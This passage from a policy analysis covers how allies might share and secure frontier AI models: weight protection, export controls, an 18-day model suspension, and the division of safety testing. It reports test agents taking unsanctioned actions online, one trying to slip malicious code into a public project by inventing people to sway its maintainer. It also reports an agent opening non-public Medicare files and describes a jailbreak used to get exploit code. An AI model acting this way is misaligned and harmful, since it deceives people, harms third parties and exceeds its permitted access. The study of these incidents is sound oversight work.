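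The same defence is much weaker at a site with many customers. If a million people each receive 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token, the site sends out 200 megabytes a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would get them all out in about 12 days. The draft also requires a network with no outside connections, for development, training and a company's internal use, so it offers little help to an ally that wants to run models for the public.

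It would also cause trouble for a joint programme with several training sites. In the earlier example, two sites that exchange updates every 500 steps each send 2 terabytes about every hour and a half. Transfers that large would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that couriers might carry reinforcement learning updates between sites once a day. They haven't settled whether encryption can protect a long-distance link against a leading state. If it can't, allies may have to train in one place for security, even though fibre links would let them use several.

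Protecting the weights alone may not preserve a developer's lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels of protection for the methods that make models better. Nobody can lock these methods in an enclave, because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can give some of them away in a short conversation. A joint programme with researchers from ten countries would have to trust far more people with these methods than an access deal in which the host only runs finished models.

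### Who is protected from whom?

The developer fears that the host will copy its model, while the host fears that the developer will read its citizens' data, change the model or switch it off. Most proposed remedies deal with the developer's fear.

Confidential computing lets a chip work on data that the machine's operator can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. If the statement is correct, the developer's server sends a key, and the chip decrypts the weights only in its own protected memory. This protects the developer from the host's technicians. It could also protect the host from the developer, because a hospital could check, before submitting patients' records, that the software won't send them to California.

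Current chips don't fully protect model weights from the host. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and code checking still depend on the server's ordinary processor. Chipmakers also don't promise to resist physical attacks, which developers have most reason to fear because a host has the machines in its own building and could spend months taking one apart. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Researchers have designed a system that doesn't rely on the ordinary processor, but chipmakers take years to build new security features.

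Splitting custody of the encryption key would give each side a say in when the model runs. The developer would encrypt the hosted copy of the weights, keep one part of the key and give the host the other, with both parts needed to decrypt it. A host that seized the disks would have only unreadable files, and the developer could stop the service by withholding its part.

To protect itself against this, a host could ask for a three-part key, any two parts of which would unlock the model, with a trusted third country holding the extra part. If the developer broke its promise, the host and the third country could run the model without it. They could also do so if the developer had done nothing wrong, so the developer would have to trust both. Keys protect the weights only in storage and transit. While the model is running, the decrypted weights are in the chips, and the developer has to rely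 on confidential computing to protect them.

Chip location checks mainly protect the exporting government from smugglers. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle. A location check could reveal that one had been moved from Norway to China.

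A location check doesn't identify who is using a chip. The cluster that ByteDance reportedly runs in Norway would pass because its chips are where they should be. The check also can't stop someone from copying weights and running them on unchecked chips elsewhere.

A developer could instead run its own enclave abroad, with its own staff in a locked area of the host's building. This protects the weights from local employees and other tenants, but not from the host government, which could send the police. The host gets little protection. Foreign staff would be running an important service on its territory, and it might reasonably demand the right to inspect their work.

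Security-clearance agreements address the risk from insiders. The SL5 draft would require anyone who enters the most sensitive areas unescorted to pass the highest of five vetting levels, and two such people would have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough, and say the companies may need government help. Norway's government could vet Norwegian technicians and the US government could accept the result, much as allies already recognise each other's clearances for defence work.

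If Norway hosts an American developer's weights, an agreement to vet local technicians protects the developer from local spies. If Norway also vets the American staff, the agreement protects Norway from foreign spies. But security clearances usually exist to protect government secrets, and weights are normally a company's property, so the two governments would need to agree on who may enter the site and who investigates a leak. Even thorough vetting of technicians would not protect the developer from the Norwegian government itself.

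### What American rules require

The United States now has fewer rules about protecting model weights abroad than it planned in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Shah and Feldman write that the rule restricted where companies could store weights and required safeguards, such as keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data.

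A related scheme let approved foreign data centres import chips without a licence for each shipment. Operators had to disclose their customers and security arrangements and accept American inspections. Their governments might also have to give assurances, as Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* explained when the scheme began in 2024.

The Trump administration declined to enforce the 2025 rule and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The replacement removes the general control on weights and the data-centre scheme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026.

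The new rule mainly concerns data centres' customers. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies from China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied data centres.

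Allied hosts still face new duties. Data centre operators have to tell their suppliers how they check customers, including for Chinese ownership. If they can't or won't, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips installed long ago can also need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company. Operators that already rent significant capacity to such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue, which could affect ByteDance's Norwegian cluster.

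Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips unless the recipient is American-owned. In the UAE, only approved buyers can avoid a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists government agencies and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The Emirati firms G42 and Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new decision.

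None of this appears to set a general standard for guards, staff vetting or weight encryption at an allied site. Individual licences can carry security conditions, but a data centre in Norway with only European customers wouldn't normally need a licence. The developer and the host therefore have to put the security terms in their own contract.

The rule may also change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for all of it. Congress hasn't passed a bill that would clearly let BIS control remote use of chips.

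### One target or many

Even if an access deal limits allies to inference, every country that hosts the model has a complete copy of the weights. A joint programme that lets each member run the model at home also puts a copy in each country, and some members may protect theirs less well than others. A country that only sends requests to a data centre in Texas adds no new copy. The open-weight fallback has no secret weights to steal, but its users still need to protect their own data and make sure nobody has altered their copy of the model.

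Keeping everything at one site, as Belfield prefers for training, leaves fewer entry points to guard, but one attack could stop the whole programme. Backups would save the weights, but a new cluster could take years to build. Choosing an American site doesn't remove this risk. Defense.info argues that computing capacity is even more concentrated a few miles from the Pentagon than in the Gulf.

A sensible compromise would be to train at one or two heavily guarded sites, store encrypted backups elsewhere, and send allies only models that are already on sale. If someone stole an ordinary released model, the developer might lose only a few months' advantage over open models. The theft of a model like Mythos could do far more harm because of its cyber abilities.

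This would have drawbacks for the hosts. Their chips couldn't help train unreleased models at night, and requests to the most dangerous models would still go to servers in the United States. But it is compatible with Leicht's access parity, which doesn't require Anthropic to run every model on Canadian soil.

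## Will each partner keep its side of the bargain?

Once a country has spent money on its role in a partnership, its partner can demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose Norway spends $500 million on a grid connection for an American company's data centre, and the company promises $60 million a year for 12 years, or $720 million in total. When the connection is ready, the company offers only $30 million a year. The next-best customer, an aluminium smelter, would pay $25 million, so Norway accepts. Over the 12 years it receives $360 million, which is $140 million less than it spent. A government that foresees this won't build the connection, and the two sides lose a deal they both wanted.

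Norway has the stronger bargaining position once the chips arrive, because the company then loses income whenever they stand idle. The government could then raise taxes or the price of electricity. The two sides can reduce this risk by spending in stages. A country that gives up training has a longer-lasting problem, because its researchers will have left and it would need years to start again.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a related danger in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks depend on a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (they call this the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The US government used SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after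 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

In a hold-up, one trading partner pressures the other. Farrell and Newman's account also covers a government that interrupts a trade both companies want to continue. Frontier AI fits their description well, because a few American companies serve the world and all of them must obey American law. These companies also hold foreign customers' data. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days to investigate misuse. An American court could presumably order it to hand over some of that data.

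### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government tested Fable before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also helped test the safeguards.

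Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model to any destination or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

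The government gave two reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well.

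The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet he applied it to every foreigner. Customers who query Fable never receive its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

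Sending model weights abroad is much more clearly an export than letting an ally use the model remotely. An ally that hosts a model in its own data centre has more physical control over it than one that only sends requests, but Washington has stronger legal grounds to stop the hosting ally from receiving the next version.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

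Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

The EU had to negotiate with the White House about access to Anthropic's AI, which it normally buys from the company. The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) that even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. When the controls ended, American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its international partners.

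The practical damage is harder to measure. Many users could switch to Anthropic's older models, and one American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to China's DeepSeek, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. The newsletter also links the suspension to a large rise in American firms' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service offering many models. But it measures the rise from before February, so the suspension can explain only part of it.

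The political effect was clearer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was not a security risk and called for swift adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). One of these, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to stop suppliers from switching off sensitive public services, as the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* explains. European experts agreed that the episode was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some wanted huge joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

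### Accident, punishment or policy?

Leicht thinks Washington used export controls to deal with a domestic cybersecurity problem because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and that officials hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had more to do with Anthropic itself. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

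Fried (2026) argues in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that Washington is extending to AI models its existing approach to advanced chips, which it withholds from rivals even when this hurts allies. The French government's advisory council on AI took the episode as proof that the "kill switch" it had warned about was real.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon can't fully explain the export control order against it, because the White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. But the order doesn't look carefully planned. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global. The most likely explanation is that officials improvised, found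 that export controls worked, and will probably use them again.

Washington's motive matters to allies because it affects how they can protect themselves. If Washington wanted a concession, an ally could offer one or threaten to retaliate. If officials weren't thinking about allies, a threat wouldn't have stopped them, though it might have made them reverse the order sooner. An exemption agreed in advance would help more. Lutnick's list of approved organisations shows that the government can grant exemptions, and allied hospitals and cybersecurity agencies could ask to be listed before the next order.

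A future order might also be easier to sustain. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost Fable too, which gave many Americans a reason to complain. If Anthropic develops a reliable nationality check, the government could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

### Threatening the chip supply

Leicht's proposed $500 billion frontier project would depend on American chips, and Washington could block them at least as easily as it blocked Fable. His answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, the allies would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, as well as memory chips if East Asian countries had joined.

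The table gives invented payoffs for such a dispute, measured relative to today's trade. The first number in each pair is Washington's gain or loss, and the second is the allies'.

| | Allies keep supplying | Allies withhold supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington sells chips** | 0, 0 | −7, −4 |
| **Washington blocks chips** | +2, −5 | −6, −7 |

Suppose Washington decides first and blocks the chips. The allies lose 5 if they keep supplying and 7 if they retaliate, because retaliation costs them sales and invites further penalties. They would rather keep supplying. If American officials expect this, they will block the chips and gain 2, whatever the allies threatened beforehand.

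Now suppose that losing the chips would ruin a project the allies value highly, so that continuing their own supplies would leave them 9 worse off instead of 5. They would then lose less by retaliating than by giving in, which would make their threat credible. Washington would have to choose between selling chips, for a payoff of 0, and a trade war that would leave it 6 worse off, so it would keep selling.

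Washington doesn't have to be certain that the allies will retaliate. If it thinks they will do so with probability *p*, blocking the chips pays only if

2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* > 0,

which means *p* must be below one in four. A threat that is probably a bluff can still work if the damage would be large. If retaliation would cost Washington only 1 instead of 6, however, blocking pays until *p* reaches two in three.

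Withholding lithography machines is closer to this weaker case, because the damage would build up slowly. Withholding memory chips would do damage sooner, but South Korea makes many of them and is one of the countries Leicht doubts would join. His shield is therefore weakest in the coalition he thinks is most likely to form.

It also depends on Nvidia lobbying Washington on the project's behalf. Leicht expects American officials to tolerate the project at first because they won't take it seriously. If it began to succeed, they might see more to gain by stopping it. If the gain in the table were 6 instead of 2, they would block the chips unless they thought the chance of retaliation was at least 50%.

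Washington could also discourage retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, invoke trade powers that cover semiconductors, or use its security relationships as leverage. Some American rules already apply to chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) says the allies may get only one chance to use their leverage, because American companies would then look for other suppliers. Leicht admits that if the allies used it to protect the project, they could not use it again to negotiate access to models. The threat makes most sense for a coalition that includes South Korea or Japan, has already spent heavily, and asks only that existing chip sales continue. It is a poor response to a three-week suspension of a model.

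### Buying off members one at a time

Washington could also persuade a member to leave. Leicht's example is Britain, which might get large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls in return. The Stanford memo likewise says Washington might use bilateral deals to stop an independent group from forming.

Washington wouldn't have to persuade every member not to retaliate. In the table, it gains 2 by blocking chips if nobody retaliates, so it would be willing to offer anything less than 2 to win over the one member whose supplies made the threat credible. That member could be the Netherlands, whose lithography machines the others couldn't replace.

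Each departure also raises the cost for the remaining countries, which gives them more reason to consider Washington's offers. If five countries share a $500 billion project equally, each pays $100 billion. If one leaves before paying, each remaining country's share rises to $125 billion, and if a second leaves, it rises to about $167 billion.

The irrevocable commitments that Leicht proposes would reduce this danger. Suppose each of the five countries has already paid $60 billion of its $100 billion. A country that leaves now saves only $40 billion, and the other four have to pay another $10 billion each instead of $25 billion. The departing country would also lose its share in a company that might become valuable. But parliaments are least likely to approve an irrevocable payment at the start, when they don't yet know whether the project will work.

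Events in June 2026 suggest that allied governments would be willing to listen to Washington. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica late that month, within weeks of the order against Anthropic, although France had at first opposed the EU's joining. Joining a supply-chain initiative doesn't rule out a joint model, but these governments evidently didn't see the suspension as a reason to avoid working with Washington.

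### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme shows that making parts for its partners does not guarantee a country's place in a joint project. Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system, the S-400, which the United States considered incompatible with the aircraft. In June 2019 the Pentagon gave Turkey until the end of July to give up the system. The first S-400 parts arrived that July, and the United States then announced Turkey's removal.

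When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, ten Turkish manufacturers were making more than 900 components for the aircraft. Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019) reports that Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said replacing them would cost between $500 million and $600 million and have "minimal impact" on the partnership. She expected Turkey to lose $9 billion of work over the life of the programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

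Her cost figure forecast one-off engineering expenses and didn't cover higher prices for the new parts. Daily Sabah reported that a programme official later told the GAO, the American government's audit office, that these prices were uncertain and other suppliers might charge more. The Pentagon also planned to take some of the money from its spare parts budget, according to The War Zone's *Pentagon Will Raid F-35 Spare Parts Budget* (2019).

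The changeover from Turkish suppliers took roughly two years longer than Lord had planned. She had hoped to stop buying from Turkey by March 2020, but in January she said some contracts would last through the year (Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule* (2020)). The GAO found that the programme had new sources for 1,005 Turkish parts, but production of 15 important ones was still too slow. Contractors said new suppliers would need more than a year to get ready. An official then told the GAO that Turkish firms would keep delivering until about 2022 (BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*).

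Making parts for the F-35 kept Turkey's factories busy for a while but didn't protect its place in the programme, since most of those parts could be replaced, if slowly. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position because nobody could replace ASML's lithography machines in two years. A country that assembles servers or makes cooling equipment for data centres would be closer to Turkey's position.

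Turkey at least had a clear condition to meet and several weeks to meet it. Anthropic's foreign customers had neither in June 2026.

### The day someone breaks the promise

Partners can try to bind one another with contracts, control over assets, or treaties. Suppose an American developer has promised Canada access to its models, and the US government then orders it to cut off all foreigners.

An access parity clause would give Canada little immediate protection if Washington ordered the developer to cut off Canadian access. The developer would obey, because its managers would otherwise risk prison. If it switched the model off for Americans too, it wouldn't have broken the clause. If Americans kept their access, Canada might be able to claim damages, but the developer would argue that it was legally required to comply. Canada could cut the power to the developer's data centre, as Leicht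 proposes for a breach of contract. This would punish the company for the US government's decision, though the company would then lobby Washington harder.

Canada could also ask for the model's weights to be held in escrow. Software buyers already use this arrangement for source code: a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops its service. For the weights, a Swiss firm might hold an encrypted copy and release it to Canada if the developer cuts off access.

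But Lutnick's order covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. A similar order might forbid the Swiss firm to release its copy of the weights, and a firm with American customers might obey. Even if the firm released them, Canada would need enough chips and trained staff to run the model, which would get no updates. Escrow could keep important services going for some months if Canada had already practised the switch.

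A guarantee of inference on home soil puts the model in a Canadian data centre from the start. If the American government ordered the service cut off, the chips would still work, but an American operator would probably shut the service down. A Canadian company that ran the site and held everything needed to decrypt the weights could continue, at the risk of American penalties. Otherwise the Canadian government would have to seize the site, which would damage later investment. The guarantee is therefore worth most when a local company can run the model without the developer's help.

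Locked-in equity addresses a different breach, in which a member leaves early. In Leicht's joint project, that member can't take its investment out. If Germany left, the company would keep Germany's money and could keep paying its staff. But if a third of the chips were in Germany, the German government could still seize them or cut their power, so members would also need to spread the data centres across several countries. None of this would restrain Washington, which would have no money in the project.

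Under a treaty, the promise would be between governments, so Canada would at least have a claim against the government that broke it. It could immediately demand consultations, start arbitration or suspend its own obligations, but no court could enforce an order to restore access to the model. Many trade agreements also contain exceptions for national security, which Washington would probably invoke. A treaty would be more useful if it required notice before any restriction and automatically exempted listed allied users. Cutting off an ally would then require a deliberate decision, which officials may not have made in June.

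The Stanford memo reports that many countries don't now consider the United States a credible long-term partner. It concludes that when trust is missing, mutual leverage matters more than promises. Combining several safeguards would help, because they fail in different ways. Canada could sign a parity clause against commercial favouritism, negotiate exemptions from export orders, and keep a model that its own staff can run.

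### When a fallback is worth its price

A fallback costs money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* the loss without a fallback, and *F* the loss that would remain with one. A fallback that costs *C* a year is worth buying if

*p* × (*L* − *F*) > *C*.

Suppose an 18-day suspension would cost a country $50 million a day without a fallback and $20 million a day with one. The fallback would save $30 million a day, or $540 million in total. If such a suspension has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the country should be willing to pay up to $54 million a year for the fallback. A fallback that costs $100 million a year would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 18.5 per cent.

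Longer cut-offs can justify more spending on a fallback even if they are much less likely. At the same daily losses, the fallback would avoid almost $11 billion of damage in a year-long cut-off. If the chance of such a cut-off is 1 per cent each year, the fallback is worth about $110 million a year, twice as much as for a 10 per cent chance of the 18-day suspension. If the country faces both risks, it can add the two amounts and spend up to about $164 million a year.

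These numbers depend on the fallback being ready. If staff needed ten days to start it, the fallback would help for only eight days of an 18-day suspension and avoid $240 million of losses instead of $540 million. The country should also leave out of its estimate any losses that an older model couldn't prevent, such as those from a cyberattack.

By the same calculation, Leicht's frontier project would be justified as insurance alone only if it saved its members more than $1.25 trillion in each serious cut-off. This assumes that the project costs $125 billion a year and that the chance of a serious cut-off is 10 per cent a year. The project would also save them nothing in its first two years or so, before it had a frontier model to offer.

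## Can safety work be assigned to a separate country?

A fallback helps a country that has lost access to a model, but it doesn't address the risk that a model is dangerous. Someone has to discover the danger, preferably before release. Britain is the obvious ally to ask because its AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests American models.

But testing is only one part of safety work. Some parts require only access, meaning that the developer lets an outsider use the model or see certain records. Other parts require control, meaning that the outsider can make the developer act against its wishes. A foreign country can do work that requires only access for as long as the developer and its government allow it, but work that requires control is much harder to send abroad.

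### Which tasks need control?

Independent testers need only early access to the model, often with its safety filters switched off so they can see everything it can do. They don't have to own the model or work near the company that built it.

The developer controls how training shapes a model's behaviour, because it chooses what to leave out of the training data and which answers to reward. A foreign institute can only suggest changes. In October 2026, for example, AISI published a study of open models that work with proteins, which found that filtering the training data is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. A company in Texas could use that result in its next model or ignore it.

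Who can monitor use depends on who runs the service. If an American developer runs the model on rented chips in Norway, the Norwegian host may see little more than the site's electricity use. If a Norwegian company runs it, that company can look for misuse itself, but the developer may miss an attacker who spreads the work across several countries. An outsider can still check how well the monitoring works. AISI has done this by attacking the systems that leading companies use to monitor their own models.

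Another country could easily write security standards, such as those for protecting model weights, but every site that holds a model has to apply them. An office in any country could also handle incident reports, but the developer usually knows about an incident first, so the office would depend on companies to report voluntarily or on a law requiring them to.

The power to stop a training run belongs mainly to the state where the company trains. Belfield proposes that these states start by requiring a risk assessment before each frontier run, later require their approval before a run can begin, and eventually decide whether a model can be released after independent tests. Britain could supply those tests, but the state where the company trains would still make the decision.

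A test just before release may also come too late. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that agents can do harm while a company is still using them for internal research. To catch that danger, someone would have to check the agents during training and be able to halt the work.

### Britain's record as a tester

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has since tested GPT-5.5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models in all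 and that governments and companies depend on the results.

Britain also spends far more on its institute than the United States spends on its centre. The Star puts the institute's government funding at £360 million, or about $480 million, and the American centre's at about $10 million for this year. The British figure must cover several years. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the institute.

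The American centre, CAISI, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

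A country without a frontier developer can test frontier models well, and at present it may do so more openly than the country that trains them. But it can't control what the developer does with the results. On 28 September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI published simulations in which the model made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have known this sooner, but AISI had no power to delay the release.

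### When the tester causes the incident

Testing abroad also creates dangers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

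AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as testers commonly do, to measure the models' full abilities. It had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that they appeared impossible to complete within the rules. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the runs live.

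The incident doesn't show how often the models would behave like this in ordinary use. For an alliance, it matters more that AISI, a British government body, was testing an American company's model and exposed people who had never agreed to take part. AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It also plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An alliance that gave all its testing to one institute would need such reviews routinely.

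Testers' access to models gives spies another target. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* relays a warning that this access could lead to stolen intellectual property or a compromised model, and that the standards for preventing this are inadequate. If ten countries each wanted their own pre-release tests, every developer would need ten secure arrangements, which is a good reason for countries to share one or two strong institutes.

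### Did Anthropic shut the institute out?

In September 2026 newspapers reported that Anthropic had kept its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Anthropic had launched it on 1 September and offered it only to approved partners. The model AISI tested in July was the earlier Mythos 5.

Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the Financial Times. The article says AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1.

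AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But AISI had not lost access to frontier models in general, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this was the policy for every new frontier model, so that the government could secure American systems first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined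 to submit a model.

In October the White House restored UK access to new AI models for safety tests after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

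Britain's AISI lost access to an important model for about six weeks, perhaps longer, despite its good reputation and years of cooperation. Its access depends on voluntary agreements. An alliance that relied on Britain for testing would want developers to promise access by contract, with a fixed number of weeks between the end of American tests and release. A contract wouldn't overrule an American export order, but a company bound by one would find it harder to give in to an informal request.

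Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators inside the company in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see training and internal use, which a test shortly before release would miss.

These are still voluntary promises by two companies, and they include permission to observe but not to halt anything. They also might not help an ally, because another export order like the one in June could remove a British evaluator from an office in San Francisco.

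### What the institutes do together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of public institutes, was founded in November 2024. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

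Its joint work concerns how to test models rather than which models are safe. In a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan and published in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The page doesn't list the United States among the participants.

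AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles the members had agreed on by February 2026, including that testers should state the purpose of each test, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous abilities. A full description helps another institute check a result, but it may also help someone repeat an attack it describes.

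The network finished its first guidance for outside testers in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also divided up some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what testers should publish, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short.

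This division of labour is modest but useful. Common methods would at least help explain why the British and American institutes disagreed about Chinese open models. The two institutes have since jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trails the leading American closed models in cyber abilities.

But the network can't give its members access to a model or order a company to fix one. Its largest member, CAISI, will also "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses it.

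### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI may have needed part of that time to notice the access, but the government could do nothing to protect its citizens until it knew.

No government had both the information and a clear duty to act. The United States has authority over OpenAI, but it has largely left AI companies to regulate themselves, and the files belonged to Australians. Australia could investigate an intrusion into its own systems but couldn't inspect OpenAI's. Britain's institute had signed a cooperation agreement with Australia's in May, but the agreement covers testing methods and research findings. Britain might test an OpenAI model thoroughly and still be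 unable to see what the company's own agents were doing.

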